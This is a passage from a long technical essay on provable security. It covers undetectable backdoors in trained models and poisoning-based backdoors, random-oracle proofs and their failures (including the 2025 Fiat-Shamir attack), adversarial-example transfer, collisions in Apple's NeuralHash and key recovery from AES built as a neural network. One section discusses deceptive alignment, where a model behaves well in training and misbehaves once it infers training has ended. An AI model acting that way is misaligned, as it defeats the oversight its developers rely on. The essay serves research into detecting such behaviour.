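4. The challenger tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender sees the complete function and can draw more inputs. The trigger has to be random. Otherwise, the attacker could take two functions that differ on one input and use either as the original, and the defender could only guess which one it was.

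A defender with unlimited time wins almost every round if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of weights. The defender trains a new model on a small sample of the suspect function's outputs and records its prediction for the given input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and raises the alarm if most predictions differ from the suspect function's output. A small sample will probably miss the inputs where f* differs from f, so the new models tend to predict f's output. The defender's error rate is provably at most about 15dε, which is 1.5 per cent if d is a million and ε is one in a billion.

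In general this defence takes exponential time, but it is efficient for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Some classes, such as decision trees, have a faster defence that involves no learning. A decision tree tests bits of the input one at a time and returns the value at the leaf it reaches. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to measure the length of the path to the leaf. Two trees that disagree on x* also disagree on every input that follows the same two paths, so if both paths were short, the trees would disagree too often. Random inputs rarely follow long paths, so a very long path suggests a backdoor. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, for example, at most about one random input in a million goes through 30 or more tests.

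No efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size logic circuits, and neural networks can compute essentially anything that such circuits can. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that if two programs behave the same, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. The attacker's f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function. The backdoored f* contains a restricted key that works everywhere except at x*, together with the wrong answer for x*. A defender would have to know the right answer at x* to notice the backdoor, but without the full key that answer looks like a random bit. Efficient defenders therefore win only negligibly more than half the time.

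### Some model, or the models people train

The theorem about circuits concerns models that the attacker designed. It leaves open whether the models that developers train defeat every efficient defender. Claims about the two kinds of model are easy to confuse, but they need very different proofs.

| Statement | Who or what determines the model | What a proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Some model defeats every efficient check | The author of the theorem | One construction and a reduction |
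| The models people train defeat every efficient check | Training | A theorem about training |
| This model can be broken | Training, before the proof begins | One bad input |
| This model resists every efficient attacker | Training, before the proof begins | An argument that covers all attackers |

Decision trees show how different the first two statements are. Every small decision tree can be written as a small circuit, so the class of small circuits, which has no efficient defence, contains a class that has a very fast one. A developer whose models all belong to a class like the second could have a check that works every time.

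Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved results about the networks that training reaches. They studied two-layer networks whose training examples are nearly at right angles to each other. A network with one neuron per example can classify all of these examples correctly and withstand changes almost as large as the examples. Yet an idealised form of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors, reaches networks that much smaller changes can fool. The same change, either added or subtracted, works on every training example, and an attacker can compute it from the training data alone.

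This failure fits the fourth explanation on the 2018 list, that people are using the wrong algorithm. It doesn't depend on a hard problem, since Vardi and colleagues write down the robust network explicitly. The theorem requires fewer examples than input dimensions, or at least that few examples lie close to the decision boundary. In experiments, however, the same change also fooled networks trained on larger datasets.

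### Gradient descent does not design cryptography

The obvious objection to the cryptographic results is that gradient descent is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function with one wrong value. Christiano and colleagues agree, and Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may be contrived.

Kaneko (2026) proves part of the objection in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and can influence training only through the labels of some examples. If the trained model follows the rule on new inputs, it has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule just as well. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn.

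Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one number in a secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy after training on 10,000 triggers, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

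The proof assumes that the defender has representative examples of triggers, which an attacker will try to hide. It also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights themselves or control the randomness of training, which the known cryptographic backdoors require. The proof is therefore useful against poisoned data, but a dishonest trainer can get around it.

Gradient descent can produce cryptography if it starts from a specially built network. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that, from such a network, gradient descent on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. A theorem that supports the objection would therefore need further conditions, such as random starting weights.

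The worst-case results rule out a general-purpose guarantee even if no trained model ever resembles these constructions. Under their assumptions, no efficient check works for every network of a given size, so a proof has to use some fact about how the model came about. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post about the 2024 paper, treats training as the adversary. It points out that an adversary without constraints always wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

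The random trigger is a constraint of this kind. The post is about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it has inferred that it is being trained. Such a model would misbehave once it inferred that training was over, so the trigger would not be random. Retraining copies of the model, as the voting defence does, might also reproduce the fault. The Alignment Research Center therefore doubts that this defence would work against deceptive alignment. It is more hopeful about using records of training, since in the circuit construction a defender with the attacker's original key could easily find the trigger.

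Ball and colleagues defend contrived examples by pointing to the history of security. In 2016, thieves took more than 60 million dollars from programs on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that people had considered a theoretical edge case. Thefts like this are a good reason to distrust models from unknown suppliers, who may have a motive to build what the theorems describe. They are much weaker evidence about honest training, where nobody is trying to hide a backdoor.

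### One bad input against every attacker

One bad input is enough to show that a model is unsafe, while a proof of safety has to rule out every efficient way of finding one. Tests on ordinary inputs are little help. In the circuit construction, f* differs from f on one input out of 2ⁿ, so if n is 100, a million random tests would find the difference with probability about 8 × 10⁻²⁵. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same work, similarly said that current training methods improve average behaviour but do not give good worst-case guarantees.

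Proving a hardness result also allows more freedom than proving a model safe. Bubeck et al. and Degwekar et al. designed the data, so they could make the hard problem part of the task. In the Blum-Blum-Shub reduction, the string of unknown origin becomes the classifier's next input. The developer of a finished network usually has no hard problem to use in a proof, because training does not normally build one into the weights. Standard hash functions also have no hard problem built in, so many cryptographic proofs replace them with a random oracle.

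## What is the random oracle model, and how far can it be trusted?

A random oracle is an ideal function that anyone, including the adversary, can query. Its answer to each new query is uniformly random and independent of all its other answers, and a repeated query gets the same answer. Fiat and Shamir used one in 1986, and *Random Oracles are Practical* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993) turned the idea into a general method. A designer defines the security goal in a setting where all parties share a random oracle, devises an efficient scheme, and proves that it meets the goal. The designer then replaces the oracle with an ordinary hash function, and the proof does not cover the resulting scheme.

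Formally, the oracle R assigns to every finite string x an infinite string R(x), with each bit drawn by a separate coin toss, and users take as many bits as they need. No computer could store such a function, since even with inputs and outputs of only 256 bits, the table would have 2²⁵⁶ rows. But a reduction doesn't need the whole table. It tosses coins to answer each new query, records the answer, and gives the same answer if the adversary repeats the query. The adversary cannot tell these answers from ones drawn in advance, because the probabilities are the same.

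Running the oracle in this way gives a reduction three powers:

- Fresh answers are uniform and independent, so an adversary who has not queried x knows nothing about R(x).
- The reduction sees every query, because the adversary has no other way to get an answer.
- The reduction may choose the answers, as long as they still look uniform and independent to the adversary.

One of Bellare and Rogaway's encryption schemes needs only the first two. Let f be a function that anyone can compute but only the recipient can invert. The sender picks a random r and sends f(r) together with R(r) ⊕ x, where x is the message. If the adversary never queries r, then R(r) is a one-time pad and the ciphertext reveals nothing about x. If the adversary does query r, the reduction finds it by applying f to each query on its list and comparing the result with the f(r) that was sent. An adversary with advantage ε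 must therefore query r with probability at least ε, and the reduction inverts f with at least that probability.

### A worked proof: full-domain-hash signatures

Full-domain-hash signatures use all three powers. They are based on RSA, where the public key is an exponent e and a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can compute xᵉ mod N from x, but recovering x from the result is believed to be infeasible without a secret exponent d. The owner of d recovers x by raising the result to the power d, mod N.

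Signing a message M as Mᵈ mod N is insecure, because anybody could pick a number x, compute M = xᵉ mod N, and present x as a valid signature on M. M would usually be gibberish, but this would still count as a forgery. In the full-domain-hash scheme, the signature is x = H(M)ᵈ mod N, and the verifier checks that xᵉ mod N equals H(M). The scheme gets its name because the hash function H has to spread its outputs over all the numbers modulo N. Rogaway's proof for signatures on hashed messages does not apply here, because it assumes that the underlying scheme is secure without hashing, and plain RSA is not.

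Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, worked out the proof with exact numbers. Suppose a forger F succeeds with probability ε. The reduction receives N, e and a random number y, and must find the number whose e-th power modulo N is y. If F requests a signature on a message, or outputs a forgery on one, without having hashed it first, the reduction makes the hash query itself to keep the counting simple. Let q be the largest possible number of hash queries, including these.

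1. Pick a random position j between 1 and q.
2. When F hashes its i-th message Mᵢ, pick a random rᵢ and answer rᵢᵉ mod N. At position j, answer y instead.
3. When F requests a signature on Mᵢ, return rᵢ. If the message is Mⱼ, give up.
4. When F outputs a forged signature x on a message M, check whether M is Mⱼ. If so, output x.

If F forges a signature x on Mⱼ, then xᵉ mod N equals the hash of Mⱼ, which is y, so x is the number the reduction has to find.

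F behaves as it would in a real attack because all the answers are uniformly random. Raising to the power e only shuffles the numbers modulo N, so rᵢᵉ is as random as rᵢ, and y was random to begin with. The reduction also has to see the queries so that it can match each rᵢ to its message. Most importantly, it can sign without d because it chooses the signature first and sets the hash afterwards. With a real hash function, H(Mᵢ) would already be fixed, and signing Mᵢ would require solving the same problem the reduction is meant to solve. Cryptographers have since proved that, for these signatures, no reduction can work if it treats the forger as a black box and has only limited freedom to choose the answers.

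The reduction succeeds only if it guesses the right position, which it does with probability 1/q. The theorem therefore bounds the forger's success rate by q times that of the best RSA inverter. Bellare and Rogaway consider a forger who sees 2³⁰ signatures and computes 2⁶⁰ hashes. Even if nobody can invert RSA with probability above 2⁻⁶¹, the theorem guarantees only that this forger succeeds at most half the time.

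*On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (Coron, 2000) reduced this loss by hiding y in many answers instead of one. The reduction answers most hash queries with rᵉ, as before, but a small share with y·rᵉ. A forgery on any message in that share is enough, because dividing it by r gives the solution. The reduction fails if F requests a signature on such a message, so the share has to be about one divided by the number of signatures requested. The loss is then about 2.72 times that number, however many hashes F computes. In the example above, the guarantee improves from one half to about 1 in 790 million.

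Bellare and Rogaway changed the scheme instead. In their probabilistic signature scheme (PSS), the signer adds a fresh random seed to the message before hashing. The forger F cannot predict the seed, so the reduction can prepare a known solution for each signature and put y into the answers to all of F's own hash queries, without guessing. Bellare and Rogaway calculated that full-domain hash, with its original proof, needs a 3,447-bit modulus to match the guarantee of PSS with 1,024 bits, a recommended size at the time. The seed and the hash that goes with it must both be long enough, though. At 128 bits each, the example they suggest, the theorem's bound on F's chance of success includes an extra term of about 0.02 at 2⁶⁰ hash queries. Reducing that term to 2⁻⁶¹ takes about 184 bits each.

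### Putting a real hash function in its place

Replacing the oracle with a real hash function is called instantiation. Bellare and Rogaway describe it as "only a heuristic whose success we trust from experience". A hash function is a short public program whose code fixes every answer, and the adversary can study it and run it privately. The reduction therefore can't observe the adversary's queries or set the answers, so the proof does not carry over.

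Replacing the oracle with a real hash function can make message authentication insecure. Suppose two parties share a key k and attach the tag H(k‖m) to each message m, where ‖ means joining two strings. If H is a random oracle, the tag of a new message looks random to anyone without the key. MD5, a popular hash function in 1993, processes its input block by block and outputs its final internal state. Someone who knows the tag of m and the length of the input can resume the computation from that state and get a valid tag for a longer message that begins with m. Bellare and Rogaway therefore considered MD5 and its relative SHA too structured to replace an oracle directly. They recommended changes such as cutting off part of the output to hide some of the internal state.

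They also required the scheme and its goal to be "independent" of the hash function, but did not define the term. Some such condition is necessary because, for any fixed hash function f, one can design a protocol in which a party receives m, queries the oracle on m, and reveals its secret if the answer is f(m). With 256-bit answers, a random oracle returns f(m) with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, but if f replaces the oracle, the party always reveals its secret.

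The model may also give the adversary too little power. A quantum computer could run a real hash function on many inputs in superposition, and a reduction cannot simply record such a query, so cryptographers have had to revise many of the older proofs.

### A scheme that no hash function makes secure

The contrived protocol can be ruled out by fixing the scheme first and then drawing the hash function at random from a large family, as with keyed hash functions, so that the designer can't aim at one particular function. This doesn't rule out every failure. In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) constructed a signature scheme that is secure with a random oracle but insecure with every efficient family of hash functions.

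The construction adds one rule to a secure signature scheme. Before signing a message, the signer runs the message as a program, with the message itself as input, and compares the result with the oracle's output on that message. If the two match, the signer reveals the secret key.

With a random oracle, no program can predict the answer, so the rule is practically never triggered and the scheme stays secure. When a real hash function replaces the oracle, the attacker submits the code of that function, including the random key that selected it from the family. The program's output then matches the hash function's, which triggers the rule and gives the attacker the secret key.

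The signer still can't run every efficient program, because some take longer than any time limit set for it in advance. In the final version, the attacker includes a short proof that the program gives the required result, and the signer only checks the proof. The known proofs of this kind also use a random oracle, but this doesn't affect the attack, because the attacker on the real scheme only has to prove a true statement.

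Canetti and colleagues call the scheme unnatural and do not suggest that published schemes have the same weakness. But the rule can be added to practically any scheme without affecting its proof in the random oracle model, so we cannot use such a proof to tell which schemes stay secure with a real hash function.

The three disagreed about what to conclude, so each wrote a separate conclusion. Ran Canetti considers the random oracle model a bad abstraction because a scheme proved secure in it may have no secure implementation. Cryptographers also leave operating systems and networks out of their models, but he believes that a protocol proved secure in those models has at least some secure implementation. He adds that the random oracle method gives up the main benefit of a reduction, because an attack on the real scheme may exploit the hash function and so need not lead to a solution of the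 hard problem.

Goldreich accepts the model at most as a sanity check, which can expose some bad designs but gives no evidence that the others are secure. At the time, he advised against even publishing proofs in the model, because readers were too likely to misunderstand them. Shai Halevi would much rather see standards built on schemes with such a proof than on schemes without one. He was uneasy that theory could not explain why the method works so well in practice. He did not believe it was pure luck, and thought it possible that attacks take longer to find, or that the successful schemes share some feature that nobody has identified.

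### Fiat-Shamir and the attack of 2025

For a long time, the known failures all involved schemes designed to fail. The most important recent exception concerns the Fiat-Shamir transform, which makes an interactive proof non-interactive. In an interactive proof, a prover convinces a verifier of a statement by answering random challenges. Suppose the prover sends 128 commitments, and the verifier replies with a coin toss as the challenge for each. If the statement is false, the prover can convincingly answer only one of the two possible challenges for each commitment, so it succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸.

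In the transformed version, the prover computes the challenges by hashing the commitments and sends everything in a single message, which anyone can check later. Fiat and Shamir used this to turn a protocol for proving one's identity into a signature scheme. A cheating prover can now try many sets of commitments in private, but with a random oracle each attempt still has only a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of success. After 2⁶⁰ attempts, the chance that any has succeeded is at most 2⁻⁶⁸.

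*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) attacks the Fiat-Shamir transform in a standard proof system based on the GKR protocol. People use versions of this system in practice. Its prover shows that a public program, given some secret input, produces a claimed output. Proofs like this can also show that a server ran a particular trained model correctly.

The attack exploits how the verifier checks the output. The prover commits to the secret input, then hashes the commitment, the claimed output and a short fingerprint of the program to get a challenge r. If the program outputs two numbers a and b, they define a straight line whose value is a at 0 and b at 1. The protocol compares the line for the real output with the line for the claimed output, but only at the point r. Two different lines meet at most once, so if r is random and has about 2¹²⁸ possible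 values, a false claim passes this check with probability at most about 2⁻¹²⁸.

Khovratovich and colleagues wrote a program that calculates a number γ and outputs γ and γ − 1. The line for this output is γ − X, which is zero only at X = γ. The cheating prover claims that the output was 0 and 0, for which the line is zero everywhere. This false claim passes if r equals γ, so the program calculates γ by running the Fiat-Shamir hash function. That calculation requires the program's own fingerprint. The program cannot contain its fingerprint, because adding it would change the program and therefore the fingerprint, so the prover supplies it as the secret input. Then γ equals r, and the verifier always accepts the claim, although no input could make the program output two equal numbers.

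Changing the hash function does not help, because the attacker can write the new function into the program. The attack works for every hash function that the system's programs can compute. Khovratovich and colleagues also show how to turn any program into one that behaves identically on every input but lets them prove a false output chosen in advance. A user would therefore have to check how a program is written as well as what it computes.

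The proof in the random oracle model does not cover this case, because no program can contain a random oracle. Here the attacker chooses the program and can put a real hash function in it. This breaks the independence that Bellare and Rogaway asked for in 1993. Fiat and Shamir introduced the transform for specific identification protocols, where an attacker had no program to choose.

Khovratovich and colleagues propose making the hash function too complex for the system's programs to compute. Designers could use a hash function that needs more successive steps, or make the prover commit to intermediate results so that the programs can be shorter. The researchers know of no attack on systems restricted in this way, but whether such systems are secure is an open question. Merely banning programs that contain the hash function would not be enough, because a general-purpose program that runs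 other programs can receive the hash function as part of its input. The researchers sketch attacks of this kind, though these are less practical or need further assumptions.

They find the result "very concerning". The blog post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls it exciting in theory but predicts no practical attacks, because the situation is "highly contrived". Both assessments are reasonable, since the attack works on a standard proof system but needs a contrived program. The practical risk depends mainly on who supplies the program. A company that proves statements about its own fixed program is in much less danger than a service that accepts programs from strangers.

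### Do such proofs count as evidence?

The course note *The Random Oracle Model* interprets these proofs as ruling out "hash-generic" attacks, which would work whatever hash function the scheme uses. The generic group model is a similar idealisation, in which the adversary can combine the elements of a mathematical group only through an oracle and cannot exploit how they are written down. According to the note, nobody has broken a practical protocol that had a random oracle proof and used a good hash function, such as SHA-1. That claim depends on what counts as a good hash function, since SHA-1 allows the same extension of tags as MD5.

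Koblitz and Menezes, who otherwise criticise security proofs, defend the model in *The random oracle model* (2015). They argue that there is no evidence that a scheme is weaker in practice because its proof needs a random oracle, and they give several examples in which designers avoided random oracles and ended up with weaknesses that the original protocols did not have. By contrast, the blog post *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) calls ideal models "bogus" and warns that they can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in reality.

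The record supports a position close to Halevi's. In the 1998 scheme and the 2025 attack, the attacker gives the hash function's code to a part of the system that runs it or checks proofs about it. A full-domain-hash signature has no such part, and for schemes like it, a proof in the model is good evidence that the design has no mistakes. The evidence is much weaker for systems that process programs the attacker chooses. But nobody has proved that this is the right dividing line, and the tags based on MD5 failed for a different reason.

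Many schemes need no random oracle. The proofs for the stream cipher, for Garg and colleagues' signed inputs and for the lattice-based networks are all in the standard model. In 1996, Bellare and Rogaway listed several RSA-based signature schemes that also need no random oracle. Most were too slow to be practical, but one by Cynthia Dwork and Naor took only two to six RSA computations per signature, though it needed some extra storage and its signatures were longer.

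Another approach is to identify the property of the oracle that a proof needs and build a function that has it. Canetti and colleagues report a construction by Kobbi Nissim for cases where some outputs are dangerous for some inputs. The function's public key is a list of random candidate outputs, and for each input the function returns the first candidate that is not dangerous. If at most half of all outputs are dangerous for any given input, 336 candidates are enough for 256-bit inputs, because the chance that some input has only dangerous candidates is at most 2²⁵⁶ × 2⁻³³⁶, or 2⁻⁸⁰. With 256-bit outputs, the list takes about 11 kilobytes. The designer must know in advance which outputs are dangerous and have an efficient test for them. No function can have every useful property of a random oracle, and cryptographers have found two properties that real hash functions can have separately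 but not together.

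## Can a trained network be treated as a random oracle, and does it matter if not?

A proof in the random oracle model relies on up to three conditions: the oracle's answers to new inputs are random and independent, the reduction sees every query, and the reduction can choose the answers. A trained network with public weights meets none of them. An ordinary hash function also fails the last two, yet cryptographers still substitute hash functions for the oracle. But a network with random, independent answers would have learned nothing, so a trained network is much further than a hash function from meeting the first condition.

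### Similar inputs get similar answers

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten classes with 95 per cent accuracy. A random oracle with ten possible answers would be right 10 per cent of the time. A tester can usually tell the two apart by sending one labelled photograph and guessing "network" if the answer matches the label. This test has an advantage of 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, which grows as the classifier becomes more accurate. A tester without labels can send a photograph twice, the second time with one pixel slightly brighter. The network will almost always repeat its answer, while the oracle will do so one time in ten.

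Training a second model does not restore independence, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that they also fool models the attacker never used to make them. With two random oracles drawn separately, a bad input for one is no help against the other. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the random seed. They computed small changes to images that made some of these networks mistake one class for another, then tested the changes on the remaining networks. The changes succeeded there about as often as on the networks used to compute them, or slightly less often.

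Networks trained from different seeds differ mostly in how they arrive at their answers, rather than in the answers themselves. When Gupta and colleagues changed the numbers at an inner layer instead of the image, the attack rarely worked on another network. They explain this with a simple model in which two networks compute the same function, but one holds the H numbers of its inner layer in a randomly rotated form. A change to the image harms both equally. The best attack on the first network's inner layer has, on average, only √(2/(πH)) of its strength against the second, or 3.5 per cent if H is 512, and half the time it pushes the output in the opposite direction from the one the attacker intended.

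*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes one reason why models share weaknesses. A network usually represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and an attacker can disturb one concept through others that overlap with it. Correlations in the data influence which concepts overlap, so models trained on similar data have similar overlaps. In artificial tasks, the share of attacks that transferred between models rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the models' arrangements of concepts became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues regard overlap as a sufficient but not a necessary cause of adversarial examples.

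Transfer varies a lot between models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer between two detectors depends on whether they share an architecture, pretraining or training data. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a standard attack transferred poorly between ordinarily trained classifiers and much better between classifiers trained to resist attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes this to adversarial training leading different models to rely on the same meaningful regions of an image. Training models to resist attacks can therefore make them less independent of one another.

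### Queries that nobody sees

An attacker who has downloaded a network can run it privately, as with a real hash function, so a reduction has no access to the queries. It also cannot set the answers, because training has fixed them all before the attacker picks an input. A reduction can still build a hard problem into the weights before the attacker receives them.

The situation improves if the developer keeps the weights secret and only answers queries, because a reduction can then simulate the server, receiving the attacker's queries and setting the replies. But the attacker can train a similar model on public data and experiment on it unobserved, and attacks that work on that model may also work on the original.

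An attacker can also work out a network's weights from its replies. Queries to a random oracle reveal nothing about its other answers, but a network's weights determine all its answers, so an attacker who has them needs no more queries. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Deep*, describe the first complete method for extracting weights in polynomial time. It extracted at least eight layers of networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, where earlier methods could barely extract three. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, found that keeping the activation function secret is not an effective protection. The networks in these attacks are tiny compared with a language model, so secrecy may still help large models in practice.

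A reduction that simulates the server also has little freedom in its replies. The attacker expects a photograph of a cat to be labelled "cat", so the reduction can choose an answer only where the attacker cannot predict it. The secret coin tosses in the ensemble of Shi and colleagues make answers unpredictable in this way, but the designer had to add them.

| | Random oracle | Good public hash function | Network with public weights | Network behind a query interface |
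|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to new inputs look random and independent | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone can tell | No | No |
| The reduction sees every query | Yes | No | No | Only queries to the server |
| The reduction can choose answers | Yes | No | No | Only where the attacker cannot predict them |

### Opposite aims

Designers of hash functions want a tiny change in the input to alter about half the output bits, so that nobody can learn anything about one output from another. But developers train a network so that what it learns from old examples carries over to new ones.

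People have repeatedly tried to train a network to imitate the cipher AES and have always failed, according to *Deep Neural Cryptography*, a talk by Shamir on joint work with three other researchers. The network can memorise the examples, but it gets new inputs wrong because a good cipher destroys all the simple patterns in the data. Conversely, if a network can learn a function from examples, then someone can predict new values of the function from old ones, which nobody can do with a random function.

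Bogdanov and colleagues add that cryptographic functions are nearly always carefully designed, and that small changes to a design can destroy its security. Most of these designs use exact arithmetic in rigid structures such as finite fields, which networks trained on noisy data cannot easily express. The researchers therefore find it remarkable that their random first layer, a natural building block for a network, has a cryptographic property, although training never changes that layer.

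### Apple's learned image hash

In August 2021 Apple announced a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users uploaded to iCloud. A cryptographic hash would miss a resized copy of a known image, so Apple used a perceptual hash, which is supposed to give similar images similar outputs. In NeuralHash, Apple's version, a network with 1.8 million weights turns a picture into 128 numbers, and a fixed matrix turns those into 96 bits. For the system to be safe, unrelated pictures had to get different hashes, even if somebody tried to make them match.

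Apple (2021) compared 100 million harmless photos with the database of known images and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million and planned to act only on accounts with about 30 matches. This was meant to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. If false matches happened by accident, independently and at the assumed rate, an account with a million photos would have about a 10⁻³³ chance of reaching 30. But this calculation doesn't cover an attacker who can deliberately produce matching images.

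Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, tested NeuralHash against such an attacker. They altered 10,000 photos, trying to give each the same hash as one of 20,580 dog pictures that stood in for the database. They succeeded with about 91 per cent, usually with barely noticeable changes. With a random 96-bit function, each success would have taken about 2⁸² attempts.

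The opposite attack, changing a photo so that its hash no longer matches, worked on every photo. Even mirroring a picture flipped 29 per cent of the bits on average. The hashes also revealed some information about the pictures' content. From the 96 bits alone, a simple classifier picked the right category out of 1,000 in 4.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

These results concern only the hash. Apple had also planned for deliberate false matches. The blog Educated Guesswork quotes Apple's description of a second, independent hash on the server that would reject them before human review. This safeguard depends on the second hash not sharing the first one's weaknesses.

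Apple delayed the system and dropped it in December 2022, according to JURIST's *West Virginia attorney general sues Apple over encryption, child pornography*. Apple later explained that a tool for scanning private data would "create new threat vectors for data thieves to find and exploit", as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Sued by West Virginia for Allegedly Allowing CSAM Distribution Through iCloud* (2026); it did not give collisions as the reason.

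Other platforms increasingly use learned image hashes to catch re-uploads of banned images, trace copied media and enforce copyright. Sun, Kim and colleagues tested eight such hashes in *Double Down on Defense* (2026). Attackers who knew the weights evaded a match 98.6 per cent of the time on average, and those who did not know them did so 20.6 per cent of the time. A new defence, which slightly alters each image before publication and compares noisy copies afterwards, reduced these rates to 11.8 and 1.3 per cent.

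The defence is also proven to guarantee that no change shorter than about 0.3 can prevent a match. For a 224 by 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of that length is equivalent to changing every value by a fifth of one of the usual 256 brightness levels. The guarantee covers only evasion. For false matches, Sun and colleagues checked that unrelated images rarely collide by accident, but they did not study attackers who force a collision.

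### Random weights do not give random answers

Networks with random weights also have adversarial examples that are easy to find, so training is not the only source of these weaknesses.

A single neuron shows why. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, each +1 or −1, and adds them up after flipping the signs of a random half. Most of the terms cancel, so the total is typically around 100 or −100. An attacker who knows which signs the neuron flips can shift every input by slightly more than 0.01 in whichever direction moves the total toward zero. Together, the 10,000 shifts change the total by slightly more than 100, which is enough to reverse its sign. With d inputs, changing each one by about 1/√d of its size is enough.

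*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proved that this also happens in random networks with several layers, as long as each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved it for two-layer networks of almost any realistic width. The attacker calculates the direction in which the output changes fastest and takes one step along it, which is enough because such a network is almost linear in a large region around any input. For networks with ReLU activations, the attacker can even choose a direction that works without looking at the input.

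Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. They also proved that some very deep random networks compute a nearly constant function. Small changes cannot fool such a network, but it is very unlike a random oracle because it gives almost the same answer to every input. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, covered convolutional networks, the type developers usually use for images, with random weights. For smooth activation functions, one step close to the shortest that could work changes the answer with at least 95 per cent probability.

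A random key makes a hash function unpredictable because the function was designed to scramble its input. A neural network stays close to linear whichever random weights are drawn, so the randomness does not make it unpredictable. The theorems that show this apply to untrained networks, however, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity.

### A cipher rebuilt as a network

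Even a function designed to look random can lose its security when implemented as a network. *Deep Neural Cryptography* (Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Shamir's talk, describes an implementation of AES in ReLU neurons with weights set by hand. The network returns the correct ciphertext when its inputs are bits, but it also accepts any other numbers, such as 0.3 or −7, which the designers of AES never had to consider. Gerault and colleagues used such inputs to recover the secret key of full AES-128 in every trial, and the running time of their attack grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

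Shamir illustrates the problem with a puzzle. A function returns 1 for one secret string of n bits and 0 for every other string. Someone who can only enter bits has to try strings until one works, which may take 2ⁿ attempts. A single neuron can compute this function. For the secret string 101, it computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. An attacker who may enter any numbers starts from 0.5 in every position and adds n to one position at a time:

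- Input (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 2.5, so the first bit is 1.
- Input (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) gives 0, so the second bit is 0.
- Input (0.5, 0.5, 3.5) gives 2.5, so the third bit is 1.

This takes n queries, so a 128-bit secret falls after 128 of them.

Gerault and colleagues also protect such networks by adding a few layers that force all outputs to zero if any input is between 0.33 and 0.66, and that round the other inputs to bits. They prove that an attacker who enters arbitrary numbers learns no more about the key than one who enters only bits. The method also works for a network that checks digital signatures, and the proof is a reduction that doesn't use a random oracle. Anyone who finds numbers that the protected network accepts as a signature can turn them into an ordinary signature that the original scheme accepts.

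The proof is correct for exact real numbers, but computers round. As with the attacks on TLS, attackers can exploit a detail that the proof left out. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an input value that the protective layers fail to turn into a bit because of rounding, and used it to recover the AES-128 key from the protected network with 128 queries. Higher precision did not help, since a suitable value exists in all four number formats they tried. They blocked the attack with a small extra step that keeps every input between 0 and 1, but whether the whole construction can be proved secure with rounded numbers is still open.

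### "No random oracle, so no reduction"

The failures above suggest a general argument against security proofs for systems that contain a trained network. It has three premises:

- A trained network does not behave like a random oracle.
- A proof that treats a component as a random oracle is no evidence about a system in which that component behaves very differently.
- Every security proof for a system with a fixed public function in it has to treat that function as a random oracle.

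If all three were true, no reduction could tell us anything about a system with a public trained network in it.

A trained network is not a random oracle, since a single query is enough to tell a good classifier from a random function. A proof that treats the network as one therefore usually gives little evidence that the real system is safe, though this depends on which property of the oracle the proof uses. If the proof only needs the attacker to be unable to guess one particular answer, a component might meet that requirement and still be far from random elsewhere, but someone would have to show that a trained network does.

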